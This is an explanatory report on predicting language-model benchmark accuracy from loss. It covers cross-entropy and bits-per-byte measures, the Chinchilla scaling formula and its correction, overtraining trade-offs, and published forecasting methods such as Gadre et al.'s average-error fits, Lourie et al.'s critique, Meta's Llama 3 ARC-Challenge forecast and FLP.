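# Predicting benchmark accuracy from task loss: methods, error margins and loss-to-loss scaling

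## Loss, benchmark accuracy and scaling laws

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or numerical weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Developers then compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A large training run costs too much to repeat, so developers want to predict the benchmark score before they pay for the run. They usually train several small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to the large model.

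Scaling laws predict a model's loss well, where loss measures how badly the model predicts text. They work less well for benchmark accuracy, which is what most people want to know. Much of the research on forecasting benchmark scores is therefore about how to predict accuracy from loss.

### Measuring loss

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. For example, if the text so far is "The capital of France is", the next token is "Paris", and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In base 2, it is exactly 2 bits. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of 0. The loss on a whole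 text is the average over its tokens.

Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so each measure converts exactly into the other. A loss of 1.39 nats is a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing evenly among four tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reported perplexities on a set of Wikipedia articles of 7.16 for Chinchilla, DeepMind's model with 70 billion parameters, and 7.75 for its larger predecessor Gopher, which are losses of about 1.97 and 2.05 nats. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats the two measures as equivalent when he proposes perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers.

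Loss per token depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the text, so it isn't directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. Suppose one model's tokens average 4 bytes and its loss is 2.0 nats per token, while another's tokens average 5 bytes and its loss is 2.5. The second model's loss per token is 25% higher because it makes fewer, harder predictions, but it predicts the same text equally well. Bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, corrects for this difference and is 0.72 for both models.

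The text used to measure loss matters as much as the unit. Validation loss is the average cross-entropy on general text held out of training, so that a model cannot do well by memorising. Developers can also hold out text of a particular kind. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from these losses, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

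Task loss is a model's loss on a benchmark's correct answers. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a question from HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most sensible continuation of a short scene. A woman is outdoors with a bucket and a dog that is trying to escape a bath, and the correct ending out of four is "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again." To compute the task loss, the researchers give the model the scene followed by the correct ending and count the loss only on the ending's tokens. They don't use the three wrong endings. The correct ending is 42 bytes long, so a model whose total loss on it is 33.6 bits has a task loss of 0.8 bits per byte on this question. The benchmark's task loss is the average over all its questions.

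### Two ways to pose a multiple-choice question

Calculating accuracy on HellaSwag requires the model's loss on the wrong endings as well as the right one. In ranked classification, the model scores each of the four endings separately as a continuation of the scene, and its answer is the ending with the lowest loss. Scores usually need some correction for length, since every extra token lowers the total probability and a short wrong ending could score better than a long right one. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation standard from the Allen Institute for AI, divides each HellaSwag ending's total loss by its number of characters. For some other benchmarks, it compares the answer's probability with the probability of the same words without the question.

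In the other format, the prompt lists all the options, labelled A to D, and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. Small models score at chance in this format, even on questions they can partly answer in ranked classification. Ranked classification only requires the model to continue a text, as it does in training, whereas picking a letter also requires the separate skill of comparing the options within the prompt and connecting the best one to its label.

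Two observations support this explanation. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MMLU, a four-option test of 57 mostly academic subjects. Its letter-format score stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while its ranked score was already informative. Bhagia and colleagues found that letter-format accuracy in a later 7-billion-parameter model rose sharply at around training step 70,000 on every benchmark they tracked. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the jump came at around step 20,000, again on every benchmark. A model is unlikely to gain knowledge of science and common sense at the same moment, so the jump seems to come from the model learning the format.

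Forecasters who work from small models therefore tend to use ranked classification, but this format can give strong models much lower scores than the letter format does. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, Gu and colleagues measured 93.7% for Llama 3 70B in the letter format and 69.0% in the ranked one. An accurate forecast of a ranked score can thus be far from the score a developer would advertise.

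### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final losses with a formula that later work usually names after Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which corresponds to the entropy of natural text. Many sentences can continue in several reasonable ways, and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of data for a finite number of steps. The researchers fit E, A, B, α and β to the measured losses.

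Hoffmann and colleagues' own constants turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure and repeated the fit. The original optimiser had stopped too early. Rounding made matters worse: printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their corrected version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

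For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.357 and the data term is 0.356. Adding the floor of 1.817 gives a predicted loss of 2.53 nats per token. Ten times as many parameters would cut the size term by 55% and leave the data term unchanged.

The additive form is an approximation. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) found that, for models trained on their data up to four times, the additive form had about three times the error of one in which the two terms interact. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) also uses a form that combines N and D differently. Any fit describes one family of models over the range tested, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows how uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast range as the target moves further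 from the small runs.

### Compute and the 20-to-1 ratio

Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a full count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate.

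With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 training tokens per parameter. The faulty constants in their formula implied about 70, which conflicted with their two other methods and with how they trained Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and got about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the ratio stayed near 20 under every interpretation of those counts.

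The ratio minimises loss for a given training budget. It takes no account of what the model costs to run afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a small model far past 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call overtraining, because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the result is cheap at inference time. The corrected formula shows the price:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOPs) | Predicted loss (nats per token) |
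|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 200 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.33 |
| 3.16 billion | 63.2 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.29 |

The overtrained model with 1 billion parameters ends up 0.04 nats worse than the 3.16-billion-parameter model that used the same compute, but it is less than a third of the size. Many developers accept that trade, and go much further. Huang and colleagues put the median for recent dense models of 1 to 10 billion parameters at 1,040 tokens per parameter. ("Dense" means that every parameter is used for every token.)

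Overtraining matters for forecasting because models trained with the same compute can have different losses, as in the last two rows of the table. A forecast can tell such models apart if it takes N and D as separate inputs rather than only their product.

### Why accuracy is harder to extrapolate

Accuracy on a four-option benchmark starts at about 25%, the level expected from random guessing. If all the small models score near that level, their scores contain almost no information about how large a model must be before accuracy improves. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so any upward trend has to flatten. A power law fitted between these two limits will therefore be inaccurate when extrapolated in either direction.

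Accuracy also ignores margins, since a question scores one if the model's top choice is right and zero otherwise. In the dog example, suppose the model's loss is 0.95 bits per byte on the right ending and 0.85 on the most tempting wrong one. If training lowers the loss on the right ending to 0.86, the model has improved a good deal but still gets the question wrong. A further drop to 0.84 makes the answer correct, provided the wrong ending has not become more probable. Over thousands of questions these flips partly average out, but the average depends on how many questions are close to flipping, which the task loss does not measure. Zhao and Ren note that nonlinear scoring of this kind can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly.

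A small difference in loss can accompany a larger difference in benchmark accuracy. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same training compute, so a forecast from compute alone would have given them the same MMLU score. Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. On one large sample of web text, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.691 bits per byte for Gopher and 0.667 for Chinchilla, a reduction of about 3.5%.

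### Two-step and direct forecasts

A two-step forecast predicts loss first, then accuracy. The forecaster fits loss as a function of N and D (or of compute), often with the Chinchilla formula, and uses the fit to predict the loss of the target model, the large model whose accuracy is being forecast. The loss may be the task loss or the validation loss. The forecaster then fits a second curve, commonly a sigmoid, that converts loss into accuracy. A direct forecast skips the loss and fits accuracy as a function of compute, or of N and D.

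Neither route has an obvious advantage in principle, so which one predicts better is an empirical question. In a two-step forecast, an error in the predicted loss carries over into the accuracy, and it grows where the curve from loss to accuracy is steep. But loss is easier to extrapolate than accuracy, and the second curve can be fitted to far more data, because every checkpoint saved during a small model's training supplies another pair of loss and accuracy values. The direct route avoids accumulating errors across two steps, but a single function then has to capture all the irregularities of accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues note that this function can be harder to fit, and that their version of it could not use the intermediate checkpoints.

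### Absolute and relative error

When comparing forecasts, it matters whether the errors are absolute or relative. Absolute error is the gap between forecast and score in percentage points, and relative error is that gap divided by the actual score. If a model scores 40% and the forecast was 42%, the absolute error is 2 points and the relative error is 5%. For a model that scores 80%, the same 2-point gap is a relative error of 2.5%, so relative errors tend to look smaller on easy benchmarks.

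Some researchers forecast the error rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong, instead of accuracy. If a model scores 40% and the forecast was 42%, its error rate is 60% and the forecast error rate was 58%. The absolute error is 2 points either way, but the relative error is 5% for accuracy and 3.3% for the error rate.

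## Forecasting average error from validation loss: 104 models and 46 tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the two-step forecast in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and used a few of the small ones to predict the large ones' average error rate across many benchmarks, rather than their accuracy on individual benchmarks. They used validation loss on general web text as the intermediate quantity. Later forecasts, such as those for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, use task loss instead.

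The researchers' two main prediction targets were models trained on RedPajama, an open corpus of web pages, source code and other text. One had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 tokens per parameter, which is 32 times the usual ratio of 20. The other had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens, which is the usual ratio. To check that their results did not depend on one corpus, the researchers also trained models on C4 and RefinedWeb, two collections of filtered web text.

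### Predicting the loss of overtrained models

The Chinchilla formula takes N and D as inputs. Gadre and colleagues rewrote it in terms of training compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M = D/N. Since C is about 6ND, N equals √(C/6M) and D equals √(CM/6). They assumed that the formula's two exponents, α and β, are equal, and the substitution then gives

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η)·C^−η

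E is still the irreducible loss. The exponent η is half of α, and a and b are the old constants A and B multiplied by 6^η. At a fixed compute budget, a higher M (more tokens per parameter) means a smaller model trained on more tokens, so the size term, with a, grows and the data term, with b, shrinks.

M appears only inside the brackets, so overtraining multiplies the reducible loss (the part above E) by the same factor at every compute budget. On a plot with logarithmic axes, models with M = 20 and models with M = 640 should lie on parallel lines. Gadre and colleagues trained models of four small sizes at ratios from 20 to 640 and found that the lines were close to parallel on all three corpora. Forecasting therefore takes little compute, because a developer can learn the slope from small models at the usual ratio and the distance between the lines from very little overtraining.

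The fit used five models. Four had 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth was an 11-million-parameter model at 320. For RedPajama, with loss measured on C4 text, the result was

L(C, M) = 1.84 + (212·M^0.136 + 367·M^−0.136)·C^−0.136

The bracket is about 563 at M = 20 and 663 at M = 640, so at equal compute the heavily overtrained model has about 18% more reducible loss. The formula gives a loss of about 2.46 nats per token for the 6.9-billion-parameter target, which used 5.7 × 10^21 FLOPs, and about 2.54 for the 1.4-billion-parameter target. Its four constants were fitted to only five small models, yet both forecasts came within 0.7% of the measured loss, or roughly 0.02 nats.

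The formula worked less well outside the conditions that produced it. Models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter fell off the trend, perhaps because the researchers had tuned their training settings at 20 tokens per parameter. Accuracy also depended on the validation text. On RedPajama's own text, the loss forecast for the overtrained model was 15.4% too high, and Gadre and colleagues suspect that near-duplicate passages in the 900 billion training tokens had helped the model. For models trained on C4, which contains little code, forecasts of loss on programming languages were often far off. Forecasts of loss on German text, which is also rare in C4, were within 7.6%.

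### From loss to average error

Gadre and colleagues then plotted average error against validation loss and saw a smooth curve, which they described with

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Err is the top-1 error, the share of questions on which the model's top answer is wrong, averaged over a set of benchmarks with equal weight. L is the validation loss. ε is the error that the curve approaches when the loss is very high, γ sets how quickly the error approaches ε as the loss rises, and k scales the gap between the error and ε. For RedPajama, the fitted values were ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715. With these values, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.9 nats reduces the average error by 1.9 percentage points, and lowering it from 2.5 to 2.4 reduces it by 2.7 points.

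Because perplexity PP is exp(L), the same relationship is a power law in perplexity:

Err = ε − k·PP^−γ

A formula of this form can be derived for a simple case. Suppose a benchmark requires an exact answer of ℓ tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 1/PP. The model then produces the whole answer with probability PP^−ℓ, so its error is 1 − PP^−ℓ. Gadre and colleagues point out that this is their formula with ε = k = 1 and γ = ℓ. Their fitted γ of 0.715 would correspond to an answer shorter than one token, so the derivation makes the shape plausible but doesn't explain the constants.

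The constants are also hard to interpret at the extremes. Random guessing on the averaged benchmarks would give an error of about 81%, somewhat below the fitted ε of 85.7%. For a model that reached the irreducible loss of 1.84, the fit predicts an error of about 26%. The largest model in the fit had only 1.4 billion parameters, so there is no reason to treat 26% as the lowest possible error.

### The two forecasts and their cost

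Chaining the two formulas predicts average error from compute and tokens per parameter. A loss of 2.46 nats gives an average error of about 47.6% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 2.54 nats gives about 49.8% for the overtrained model. Gadre and colleagues report relative errors of 0.05% and 3.6% for these forecasts, which is about 0.02 and 1.8 percentage points at these error rates.

The five models in the loss fit used 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs in total, over 300 times less than the overtrained target. The error fit needed a sixth model, with 1.4 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, which raised the total to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOPs and accounts for roughly nine-tenths of it. That total is still about 20 times less than the 6.9-billion-parameter target used.

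Leaving out the larger pilot model raised the relative error of the 6.9-billion-parameter forecast from 0.05% to 10.64%, which is about 5 percentage points in absolute terms. On RefinedWeb the error rose from 2.94% to 15.79%, but on C4 it rose only from 0.14% to 0.42%. Predicting accuracy apparently requires larger pilot models than predicting loss does.

The reported compute savings leave out an earlier search over 435 small models, which the researchers ran to find good architectures and training settings. A team without a tested recipe would need to run a similar search. The 0.05% error was the best of the three forecasts at 6.9 billion parameters. The 2.94% error on RefinedWeb is probably a better guide to what a developer should expect, because the forecasts came from fitting a curve with three constants to only six models.

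The order of the forecasts can matter more than their exact values when researchers choose between training runs. Gadre and colleagues ranked their nine largest models by predicted error and by actual error, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88.

### Choosing 17 tasks and averaging them

The researchers started from 46 tasks in LLM Foundry, an evaluation suite from the company MosaicML. Guessing scores 25% or 50% on the multiple-choice tasks and about zero on those that require the model to produce the answer itself. The main average used only the 17 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points above chance. These included HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, but not MMLU.

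This rule makes forecasting easier because a task on which small models can only guess gives the fit almost nothing to extrapolate. The rule didn't use the target models' scores, which would have been a more serious problem. But it relied on models trained on up to 99 billion tokens, and one such run uses about four times as much compute as the whole loss fit.

Selecting tasks mattered less than averaging over many of them. When Gadre and colleagues averaged all 46 tasks, the relative error for the 6.9-billion-parameter models stayed below 3%. When they raised the selection threshold, the forecasts became unreliable only once a handful of tasks remained. The 46-task result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a task on which every model scores at chance adds only an easily predicted constant to the average. A good forecast of that average is therefore little help in predicting when a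 model will start to improve on MMLU.

Averaging helps because independent misses partly cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tasks each miss by 5 points in random directions, their average typically misses by only 5/√17, or about 1.2 points. Some of this randomness comes from tests with few questions. COPA, a test of cause and effect, has 100 questions, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 4.6 points. On Novel Concepts, which has 32 questions, each answer is worth 3.1 points. Averaging also smooths out jumps, since a gain of 34 points on one task moves a 17-task average by only 2 points. Averaging doesn't help with misses that share a cause, such as a wrong forecast of the loss.

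The forecasts for single tasks were far worse. These are the relative errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models:

| Benchmark | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBookQA | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

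If a model got 35% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a relative error of 80% would be a miss of 28 percentage points. The single-task fits were also unstable. Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model reduced the relative error of the HellaSwag forecast on RefinedWeb from 82% to 6.5% and that of the ARC-Easy forecast on C4 from 29% to 0.9%, but it raised that of the OpenBookQA forecast on C4 from 17% to 96%. Adding a larger model should normally improve a forecast, so when it makes one this much worse, either the curve has the wrong shape for that task or the scores are too noisy to fit it reliably.

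Gadre and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and left single-task forecasts to future work.

### Only 18 of the 46 tasks scaled predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the same data one task at a time. They plotted each task's accuracy against validation loss, fitted the exponential curve proposed by Gadre and colleagues, and sorted the results into six patterns. They found predictable scaling, meaning steady improvement with little scatter around the trend, on 18 of the 46 tasks (39%).

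The other 28 tasks fell into five patterns. In inverse scaling, accuracy gets worse as the loss improves. For example, scores might fall from 52% to 47% while the models become better at predicting text. On nonmonotonic tasks, accuracy changes direction at least once, as it did on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. On noisy tasks, accuracy improves overall but varies widely, so two models with nearly the same loss might score 40% and 50%.

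On trendless tasks, accuracy is flat or so scattered that no direction is visible. MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, is an example of the flat case. Gadre and colleagues had noticed that their models scored around chance on it. In breakthrough scaling, accuracy starts flat, rises abruptly and then levels off. The plots from the original experiments show such a step on CS Algorithms, a set of simple computer-science problems.

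CommonsenseQA and CS Algorithms are both among the 17 tasks in the main average. A forecast can therefore predict an average to within a fraction of a point even though some of the tasks in it follow no simple curve, so the two papers' results are compatible. The results from Gadre and colleagues are encouraging for someone who wants a rough measure of overall quality, but those from Lourie and colleagues are more relevant to a developer who cares about one benchmark.

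### Changing the validation text

Lourie and colleagues also showed that a comparison between training corpora can depend on the text used to measure loss. They compared the models trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama, using CoQA, a test in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage. The RedPajama models were more accurate at a given loss when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models were more accurate when it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

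Each model has the same CoQA score in both plots, and only the losses differ. The ranking probably reverses because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model trained on C4 and one trained on RedPajama both have a loss of 3.0 on C4 text, but the C4 model scores 20% on CoQA and the RedPajama model scores 25%, so RedPajama looks better. On code, the RedPajama model has a loss of 1.5, while the C4 model, which has seen hardly any code, has a loss of 2.5. A C4 model would have to be much larger to reach 1.5 on code, and that larger model might score 40% on CoQA, so C4 looks better at equal loss on code.

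The effect was milder on HellaSwag. Models trained on the two corpora followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models appeared well ahead when it was measured on code.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses validation loss to choose between training corpora. It is less of a problem when forecasting for one corpus, because you can keep the validation text fixed and fit a curve to models trained on the same data. Gadre and colleagues did this, fitting a separate error curve for each corpus, and warned that comparing models from different corpora by a single validation loss could mislead.

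### CommonsenseQA in two studies

A pattern found in one experiment may not hold in another, even with the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared the models from Gadre and colleagues with 200 checkpoints from DataDecide, using loss on C4 and the ten tasks that both projects shared. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose training data with small experiments. The 200 checkpoints came from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters.

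On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was nonmonotonic for Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a clean curve for DataDecide's. The two projects used different model architectures and evaluation software. Gadre and colleagues used LLM Foundry, which gives CommonsenseQA fewer answer options than DataDecide's version and includes ten worked examples in the prompt. DataDecide used the OLMES standard, which includes five. The two systems can also differ in whether the model picks a letter or ranks the answers as continuations, and small models are very sensitive to that choice. Lourie and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so their comparison can't establish which one mattered.

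BoolQ, by contrast, had a visible trend in the first project but none in DataDecide. Lourie and colleagues do explain this difference, saying that the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show. MMLU improved with lower loss in both projects, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed greatly.

A mistake in evaluation software can also produce an irregular curve. The LLM Foundry version of SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, had errors in its answer key, and Gadre and colleagues used that version in at least some of their experiments.

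### How much of the critique applies to task loss

The 39% figure probably underestimates the share of benchmarks that can be forecast, because it depends partly on which curves count as predictable. Lourie and colleagues looked for tasks that become roughly linear after a simple transformation of the loss, and they classed breakthrough tasks as irregular. In their preprint, however, they describe these tasks as better fitted by a sigmoid, the curve that many two-step forecasts use. A sigmoid could handle some of them if the pilot models have already reached the rising part of the curve. If every pilot model is still on the flat part, many different sigmoids will fit equally well and the forecast will be close to a guess.

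A flat line on MathQA may also only mean that the models were too weak for the test. Of the 104 models, 95 had 411 million parameters or fewer, and on 29 of the 46 tasks, accuracy at 154 million parameters had not reached 10 points above chance. Experiments with larger models give this explanation some support. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, which covers models with up to 17 billion parameters, finds that a simple law describes accuracy well at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. But forecasters work from small models because large ones are expensive, so a task that becomes predictable only at large scale is still hard to forecast cheaply.

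Some of the noisy and trendless tasks probably look that way because they have few questions. Two of the 46 tasks have only 60 questions each, which gives a standard error of up to 6.5 points, enough to hide a modest trend. The six patterns are also defined only informally, so another researcher might sort the borderline tasks differently.

Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for the irregular tasks, although it does affect small models badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and could not recover a usable scaling law for loss when they tried only 4 or 16 training settings per model size. They got an imprecise law with 64 settings and an accurate one with 256. Gadre and colleagues did not retune their models for each ratio of tokens to parameters, so some of their losses may have been higher than necessary.

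However, the 2026 paper also relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their settings or architectures differ. If that holds, a badly tuned model still lies on the same curve from loss to accuracy. Bad tuning could then make a forecast of the loss inaccurate, but it could not make accuracy on CommonsenseQA rise and then fall as the loss improves.

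A forecaster who uses task loss measures loss on the benchmark's own correct answers, so there is no need to choose between validation texts such as web pages and code, although the training data can still shift how loss on one dataset relates to loss on another. Task loss should also track benchmark performance more closely than average loss on general text, most of which is unrelated to the benchmark's questions.

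Other parts of the critique still apply. Task loss ignores the wrong options in a multiple-choice test. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that a forecast of accuracy must also predict how much probability the model gives to particular wrong answers. Accuracy can therefore stall or fall while task loss improves, so nonmonotonic and inverse scaling remain possible. Breakthrough tasks are still hard to forecast when all the pilot models score near chance, and a test with 60 questions is just as noisy whichever loss the forecaster uses.

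Changing the number of options, the worked examples or the answer format can change the accuracy at a given task loss, so a forecaster who changes the evaluation has to score the pilot models again and refit the curve. Lourie and colleagues recommend plotting the data for each task, even when the evaluation is fixed, to check that a predictable trend exists before extending it.

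## Llama 3 and other early forecasts of single benchmarks

Gadre and colleagues could forecast the average score on 17 tasks but not the score on each one. In 2024, two projects published two-step methods for forecasting scores on single benchmarks.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an earlier, direct forecast. The company predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, by extending a power law in compute from models that used at most a thousandth as much. It registered the predictions before training ended, and they were accurate for most difficulty levels, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

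### Meta's forecast for Llama 3 405B

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) forecasts how Llama 3 405B would score on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs.

The forecast reused the small runs Meta had used to choose the model's size. Meta set several compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs and trained models of different sizes at each, ranging overall from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. At each budget, validation loss fell and then rose as size increased, so Meta fitted a parabola to the losses and took its minimum as the compute-optimal model. Extrapolating these minima to the full budget suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta built.

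Meta then measured the compute-optimal models' task loss on ARC-Challenge, defined as the negative log-likelihood per character of the correct answer. Meta fitted a straight line from training compute to this loss, presumably using the logarithm of compute, since a line in raw FLOPs would soon have predicted a negative loss. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss by the same amount. The line has no term for irreducible loss, so its predictions must become too optimistic if it is extended far enough.

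Compute could be the only input because the compute budget determines both N and D for a compute-optimal model. Bhagia and colleagues point out that Meta examined only such models. The fit would not directly apply to the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which Meta trained for much longer than is compute-optimal.

Meta fitted a sigmoid to both the small models and its older Llama 2 models to convert task loss to accuracy. The largest Llama 2 model used about 8 × 10^23 FLOPs, roughly 80 times as much as the largest of the small models, so it probably supplied data at higher accuracies than the small models could reach. Because the Llama 2 models had different training data and a different tokenizer, Meta had to assume that models from both families have about the same accuracy at the same task loss.

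Llama 3 405B, the target model, used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. That is 3.6 orders of magnitude, although Meta describes the extrapolation as more than four. The sigmoid required much less extrapolation, because the target used only about 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model. The forecast was slightly too low. Meta plotted the result but did not report the error as a number.

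### What one benchmark can show

Meta's result shows that a two-step forecast can work on a single benchmark over a very long extrapolation, but not how often the method works. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as low as 5%. Meta published the forecast only for ARC-Challenge, so readers can't tell whether the method would have done as well on MMLU or HellaSwag. According to a University of Toronto lecture slide on the method, other benchmarks are less predictable.

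ARC-Challenge was also fairly easy for such a strong model. Meta reports 96.1% for the pretrained 405B model, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.1 points, though it may have used a different evaluation setup for the forecast. A sigmoid is nearly flat close to its ceiling, so a sizeable error in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted accuracy. If the forecast had been 94%, the relative error in accuracy would have been only 2.2%, but the predicted error rate of 6% would have been 54% higher than the actual 3.9%.

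Forecasts for weaker models on the same benchmark have been much less accurate. Bhagia and colleagues also fitted a sigmoid from task loss to accuracy, but they did not include any older, stronger models in the fit. The first version of their paper gave forecasts that were 10.4 and 11.1 points too low for two OLMo 2 models that scored 61.9% and 63.8% in the ranked format.

### FLP: from compute to pretraining loss to score

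*Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) forecasts six benchmarks with a method called FLP, for FLOPs, loss and performance. The intermediate quantity is pretraining loss, measured on held-out text from five domains: mathematics, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and general text. It is therefore a validation loss and doesn't depend on the benchmark.

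The researchers trained 12 small models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters on RedPajama, at about 180 tokens per parameter. The targets had 7 and 13 billion parameters and used about 5 and 10 times as much compute as the largest small model. FLP consists of two simple formulas:

L(C) = (C/C₀)^−α

P(L) = w₀ + w₁·L

L is the validation loss, C is the training compute and P is the benchmark score. The researchers fitted C₀ and α to the final losses of the 12 models and fitted w₀ and w₁ separately for each benchmark.

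Every small model is useful for the first formula because loss improves steadily with compute, even while a benchmark score stays at chance. For the second, Chen and colleagues used only models that already scored above chance. They saved 30 evenly spaced checkpoints during a training run, kept those whose loss had improved, and discarded any that scored less than 5 points above random guessing.

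They needed this filter because benchmark scores tend to stay flat until the loss drops below some threshold, and a straight line can't fit both the flat part and the rise. In an invented example, five checkpoints with losses of 2.8, 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0 score 25%, 25%, 25%, 35% and 45% on a four-option test. If the trend of the last two continues, a model with a loss of 1.8 will score 55%. A line fitted to all five checkpoints predicts only 46%, because the three at chance make it too shallow.

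On most of the benchmarks, a model needed more than 5 × 10^20 FLOPs to beat chance, so the filter left only about three of the 12 final models. The intermediate checkpoints make up for the lost data, provided that a half-trained large model and a fully trained small one with the same loss get about the same score. Chen and colleagues relied on earlier evidence for this assumption. In their own data, the straight lines explained an average of 93% of the variance in scores.

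### How accurate FLP was

The six benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, the reading test RACE, the trivia test TriviaQA, HumanEval and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). In the last three, the model must generate an answer.

 FLP's relative errors stayed within 5% on all six for the 7-billion-parameter model and within 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The larger error for the 13-billion-parameter model may come partly from its lower ratio of training tokens to parameters, as well as from the longer extrapolation. Chen and colleagues trained both target models on the same 1.26 trillion tokens, which is about 97 tokens per parameter for the larger model and 180 for the smaller one. A formula whose only input is compute can't account for that difference.

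On MMLU, all 12 small models scored at chance, so FLP could not be fitted to their scores. The researchers instead used checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model and forecast the 13-billion-parameter model's score with a relative error of 3.54%. But training the 7-billion-parameter model took about half as much compute as training the larger one, so this approach would save a developer little.

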